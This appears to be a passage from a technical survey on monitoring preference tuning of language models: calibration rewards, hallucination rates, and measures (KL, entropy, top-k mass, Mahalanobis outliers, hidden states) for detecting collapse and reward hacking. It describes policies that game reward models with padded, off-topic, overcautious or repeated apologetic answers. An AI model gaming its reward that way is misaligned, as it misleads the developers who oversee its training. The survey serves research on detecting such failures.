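A reward that passes the theoretical test can still lower accuracy in practice. A model trained with one such reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, solved 33% of the easy problems in a mathematics dataset, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer.

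### Rewarding agreement in meaning

CSR, a method from Yu and colleagues, samples eight answers per question and adds a bonus to each answer's correctness reward, based on how many of the other samples agree with it in meaning. The bonus rises with agreement if the answer is right and falls with agreement if it is wrong. The method does not use stated confidence scores.

Suppose three of eight sampled answers are Canberra, three are Sydney, one is Melbourne and one is Perth. Each Canberra answer matches two of the other seven and gets a bonus of 0.29. Each Sydney answer differs from five and gets 0.71, while the Melbourne and Perth answers each get 1. If the bonus and the correctness reward have equal weight, the totals are 1.29 for Canberra, 0.71 for Sydney and 1 for the other two. Ordinary RLVR would give all the wrong answers zero, so nothing would discourage the model from settling on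 Sydney.

After training, confidence is exp(−entropy over meanings), which is 1 if all samples have the same meaning and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and three other question sets.

| Model | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CSR | AUROC: RLVR | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
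| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The comparison with RLVR is fairer than the one with RLCR, because Yu and colleagues measured confidence from 16 samples for both methods in the RLVR comparison but used a single stated score for RLCR. Even the original Llama model, measured by sampling, had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than RLCR's 0.70.

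Average accuracy with CSR was at most 2 percentage points lower than with RLVR, but the gap was larger for Llama on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 27.0% with CSR and 30.8% with RLVR. Without the correctness reward, Llama's accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. CSR is also designed to make correct answers more alike, which suits factual questions but not requests for stories or opinions. Since it does not train the model's stated confidence, users benefit only if a developer samples several answers and acts on how much they agree.

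### How often current models guess

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests language models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* describes the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, has a rate of 25%. One that gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and declines 2, has a rate of 80%, although it makes fewer errors.

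In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Rates can also change quickly within one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

These figures vary widely between models, but they do not show that preference tuning is the cause, because the test compares finished models that differ in data, size and every stage of training. Artificial Analysis instead points to benchmarks, most of which reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, so developers gain by training models to attempt every question.

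## Which measures give warning, and what each misses

Developers can monitor preference tuning using the training loss, the probabilities the policy assigns to answers, the text it writes and its hidden states. Margin and ranking accuracy are the easiest measures to record, but they are the least useful for detecting collapse.

### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Reads | Access needed | What moves it | What it does not reveal |
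|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin and ranking accuracy | Training loss, or the same scores on held-out pairs | Preference pairs and log-probabilities | A wider gap between chosen and rejected answers | Any kind of collapse; both can improve throughout |
| Chosen-answer log-likelihood | Probabilities of fixed answers | Preference pairs and log-probabilities | Displacement, squeezing, a shared shift | Where the lost probability went, so neither distributional collapse nor degeneration |
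| KL divergence | Probabilities of the policy's own answers | Samples, and log-probabilities from both models | Any departure from the reference model | Whether the policy narrowed or moved elsewhere |
| Token entropy | Next-token probabilities | Log-probabilities of many tokens | Sharpening, or a rival token gaining ground | Many wordings with one meaning; certainty about a wrong token |
| Text variety | Sampled text | Several samples per prompt | Fewer different answers, including fewer mistakes | Representational collapse; nonsense, which looks varied |
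| ECE | Answer probabilities or stated confidence | Questions with known answers | A change in confidence without a matching change in accuracy | Loss of variety in open-ended answers |
| Effective rank | Hidden states | Model weights and a fixed set of texts | Variation concentrating in fewer directions | A shared shift; sharper predictions from larger hidden states |
| Shared shift | Hidden states | Weights of both models and a fixed set of texts | Any common movement, including harmless movement from SFT | Loss of variation; strings of unrelated words |

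KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not how it has changed. Suppose the reference model gives each of 100 ordinary answers a probability of 0.99% and each of 100 strange answers 0.01%. A policy that always gives the same ordinary answer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, and so does a policy that spreads its probability evenly over the strange answers. Splitting the KL divergence into cross-entropy minus entropy distinguishes the two policies, giving 4.6 − 0 for the first and 9.2 − 4.6 for the second.

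None of the eight measures detects preference collapse, because none compares how often the policy gives an answer with how many raters prefer it.

### Training signals and the quality of answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether training signals track the quality of a model's answers. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the margin between preferred and rejected answers is large enough, and tried six settings of each. They measured quality as a win probability, using a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

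Larger margins did not reliably bring a higher win probability. In the DPO and IPO runs, very large margins coincided with a decline in win probability after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints had mid-range log-likelihoods for both chosen and rejected answers. A peaked curve fitted the relation between chosen-answer log-likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

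The best log-likelihood depends on the task. Shi and colleagues also found that models with a higher chosen-answer log-likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions. A developer who stops training when chat performance peaks may therefore lose some factual recall.

Ranking accuracy can even point the wrong way, as it did in the 17 Llama-2 runs of Li, Javanmardi and colleagues. Training loss is not much more reliable. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping RLHF runs early. A rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of those with reward hacking and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both. A rule that used evaluation scores stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct, but the reliability of such a rule depends on the quality of the evaluation.

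### Two signals from the top ten tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two other warning signs, both calculated from the policy's ten most likely next tokens. One is a fall in the entropy of the distribution over these tokens, and the other is a fall in their total probability, the top-k mass. The table illustrates the difference using three tokens instead of ten. Their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one before the entropy is calculated.

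| State of the policy | Top three probabilities | Top-k mass | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One token dominates | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Probability spreads thinly | 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

A fall in entropy is a sign that probability is concentrating on one token, which barely changes the mass. If probability instead spreads into the rest of the vocabulary, the text becomes increasingly random. The warning sign is then a fall in the mass, and the entropy can even rise.

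Both patterns occurred in training. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy first rose, as the chosen answers lost probability to alternatives, and later fell. The win probability often reversed direction at about the same time. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the top-k mass shrank and quality declined. In the DPO and IPO runs, the number of distinct n-grams across prompts kept growing after the entropy started to fall, probably because irrelevant and nonsensical words also add to the count.

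Shi and colleagues call the two signs strong predictors of decline, but their evidence is mostly that the signs change direction at the same time as quality, which gives little advance warning. A fall in entropy can also be harmless if the model is becoming more certain of the right answer.

Normal entropy also doesn't prove that a model is healthy. In the earlier two-token example, the shared shift lifted the wrong token by 8 nats and raised the entropy. If it had lifted that token by 12 nats, the entropy would have been the same as before the shift, but the model would have given the wrong token the probability it had previously given the right one.

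Li, Javanmardi and colleagues measured a variant of top-k mass, the share of probability that remained on the *original* model's ten most likely tokens. Across their 17 runs, this share correlated at 0.74 and 0.87 with the win rates from two reward models. It drops when a rare token takes over, whereas ordinary top-k mass stays high because the token enters the policy's own top ten. Neither version detects concentration on a token that was already among the ten, so entropy is still needed.

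### How early the warning comes

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The signs include falling entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards and sudden jumps in KL divergence. The guide ranks entropy as the most predictive. These signs are less useful as warnings if they also appear often in runs that stay healthy.

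In RLVR, low entropy may be a warning even before reinforcement learning starts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that SFT checkpoints with lower entropy did worse after reinforcement learning. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy beforehand ended up the worst. But the accuracies before reinforcement learning ranged only from 15.1% to 18.7%. If each came from 128 single attempts, its standard error would be about 3.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the range.

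The shared shift gave the most advance warning. In seven of nine model families, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found the future well token among the shift's eight most favoured tokens, up to 1,200 steps before that token took over. But they searched completed runs, so they already knew which token to look for. Every shift has eight most favoured tokens, so the list cannot serve as an alarm without a threshold such as the dose.

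### Outliers in a reward model

A policy that exploits a reward model often writes answers unlike those of the SFT model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for such answers in a reward model's latent space, the space of vectors from which it calculates scores. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, which means that training penalises these vectors for carrying information that does not help predict which answer people prefer.

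They first run the SFT model's answers through InfoRM and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the latent vectors. For a policy answer with latent vector s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

D measures distance from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose the SFT vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. A vector 10 units from the mean has D = 1 if it lies along the first axis and D = 10 if it lies along the second, although its ordinary (Euclidean) distance is 10 in both cases.

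If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an ordinary answer lies at least that far out. In two dimensions, 1% of ordinary answers have D² above 9.2. The vectors in the example have D² of 1 and 100, so only the second, which lies along the narrow axis, is an outlier. Miao and colleagues measure the severity of reward hacking by the share of a policy's answers beyond the 1% threshold.

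The tests used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a policy trained against a standard reward model, the share of outliers was low at first and later rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of the policy's answers also fell late in training. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking, such as overcautious, off-topic or padded ones, lay much further out than normal answers. This held on 15 datasets.

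Training against InfoRM kept the share of outliers low and improved the answers. With Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer in 58.5% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 13.9%. Adding a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance reduced the outliers further, but this is weaker evidence of better behaviour because the penalty directly trains the policy to avoid outliers.

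The method depends on the choice of distance and latent space. With Euclidean distance, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance, nearly all values were close to zero. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers were not reliably hacked answers, so a developer would have to train an InfoRM model to use the method.

An outlier may also be an unusually good answer. A policy that gives every user the same ordinary answer to a prompt may produce no outliers, so it could look healthier than the SFT model by this measure even though its distribution has collapsed.

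### Hidden states of over-optimised answers

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, examined the policy's hidden states instead of a reward model's. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted answers by hand into eight over-optimised and eight normal ones. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each prompt and answer, then compared these averages by cosine similarity.

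The mean similarity was 0.67 among over-optimised answers, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups. Over-optimised answers therefore resemble one another, though slightly less than normal answers do, and their distance from the normal group distinguishes them.

This separation may reflect the content of a particular exploit. In an example from the same paper, the reward model gave high scores to apologies, so the policy kept apologising. Similar apologies would produce similar hidden states even if over-optimisation had no general signature. A detector based on one exploit has not yet been shown to detect another.

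### Why scoring answers one at a time misses collapse

Suppose a policy can write ten different stories for a prompt, and a judge gives each of them 8 out of 10. Before tuning, the policy writes each story 10% of the time. After tuning, it always writes the same one. The average score is

sum of π(y) × q(y) over all answers y

where q(y) is the judge's score. It is 8 in both cases. The variance and the lowest score don't change either, since every sampled answer still scores 8. If the surviving story scored 8.1, the collapse would even look like an improvement. A win rate against fixed answers has the same problem, because it also averages a value that belongs to each answer separately.

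Detecting the collapse requires comparing at least two answers to the same prompt. The chance that two samples contain the same story is the sum of π(y)², which rises from 10% to 100% during the collapse.

*Evaluation Blindness* cites a study of deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Scores can also miss changes in quality, because a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

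### What can distort the measurements

Answer length affects any measure that adds up values over tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, the KL divergence is 5 nats for a 100-token answer and 12.5 for a 250-token answer. A policy that only starts writing longer answers can therefore seem to move further from the reference model. Huang, Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting KL per token, but their values can't be compared with whole-answer figures. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between output length and chosen-answer log-likelihood in either model they tested.

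Sampling settings can hide a failure. To judge quality, Shi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 75% of the probability. The total probability of the ten most likely tokens could fall from 98% to 80% without any other token appearing in the judged text. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without a cut-off would reveal the change earlier.

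A small number of samples can hide even a large loss of variety. Suppose the reference model has 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt and the policy has 100. Their true entropies differ by 2.3 nats, but estimates from the answer frequencies in 16 samples average about 2.76 and 2.67 nats, because most of the samples are different in both cases. The probability that two samples match still differs tenfold, at 0.1% for the reference model and 1% for the policy, but estimating it requires many prompts or many more samples.

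Too little data can also make effective rank too low and ECE too high. The effective rank of 500 hidden states cannot exceed 499, even if each has 5,120 entries. A perfectly calibrated model that is 50% confident in every answer has an expected ECE of about 0.12 with 10 questions, but only about 0.01 with 1,000.

The Vendi score and mean embedding distance depend on the choice of embedding model, just as outlier detection depends on the latent space. If the embedding model places all answers on the same topic close together, both measures will understate how much the answers differ. Researchers should use the same embedding model for every checkpoint and check the result with a method that doesn't use embeddings, such as labelling the idea in each answer.

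Whether a collapse appears can depend on centring, which means subtracting the mean vector. If hidden states vary equally in two directions and training shifts them all by 10 standard deviations along one of them, the effective rank stays at 2 with centring but is 1.06 without it.

Centring would also change the similarities that Huang, Xia and colleagues report. If the vectors had equal lengths and both groups were large, subtracting the overall mean would make the similarities roughly 0.3 within each group and −0.3 between groups. Subtracting each group's own mean instead would remove the separation between the group averages.

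A programming error can also make a measure wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in the widely used training library TRL that replaced per-token values with an average over the answer when correcting the KL term. Loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published formula.

### The smallest useful set

Three collections of data would be enough to separate the kinds of collapse: sampled answers, hidden states and outside judgements.

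At least 16 answers per prompt should be sampled from both the policy and the reference model at a temperature of 1. Grouping the answers by meaning shows distributional collapse. The reference model's log-probability per token for the policy's answers helps detect strings of unrelated words, which variety measures count as diversity. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained SimPO from an SFT model for three times as long, the average negative log-probability of the trained model's answers under the SFT model rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token. Endless repetition needs a separate count, because the reference model may also assign a high probability to another repeat once a loop has started.

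Hidden states from both models on the same texts are used to compute the effective rank and the shared shift, and to identify the tokens that the shift favours. Both measures are needed because each misses what the other detects.

The outside judgements are raters' preferences on prompts without a single correct answer, and the known answers to factual questions. Comparing the share of raters who prefer each kind of answer with the share of sampled answers of that kind reveals preference collapse. The known answers show whether a narrower policy is more accurate or only more confident, and expected calibration error (ECE) can measure the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

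This set excludes margin, ranking accuracy and chosen-answer log-likelihood because none of them can be used to distinguish kinds of collapse. KL divergence requires no further data because the sampled answers already come with log-probabilities from both models. Detecting over-optimisation without collapse still requires a quality judge that was not used in training. Sampling and judging answers at every step would require a lot of resources, so developers could track token entropy and the probability mass on the reference model's top ten tokens continuously, and run the full set of measures when either changes direction.
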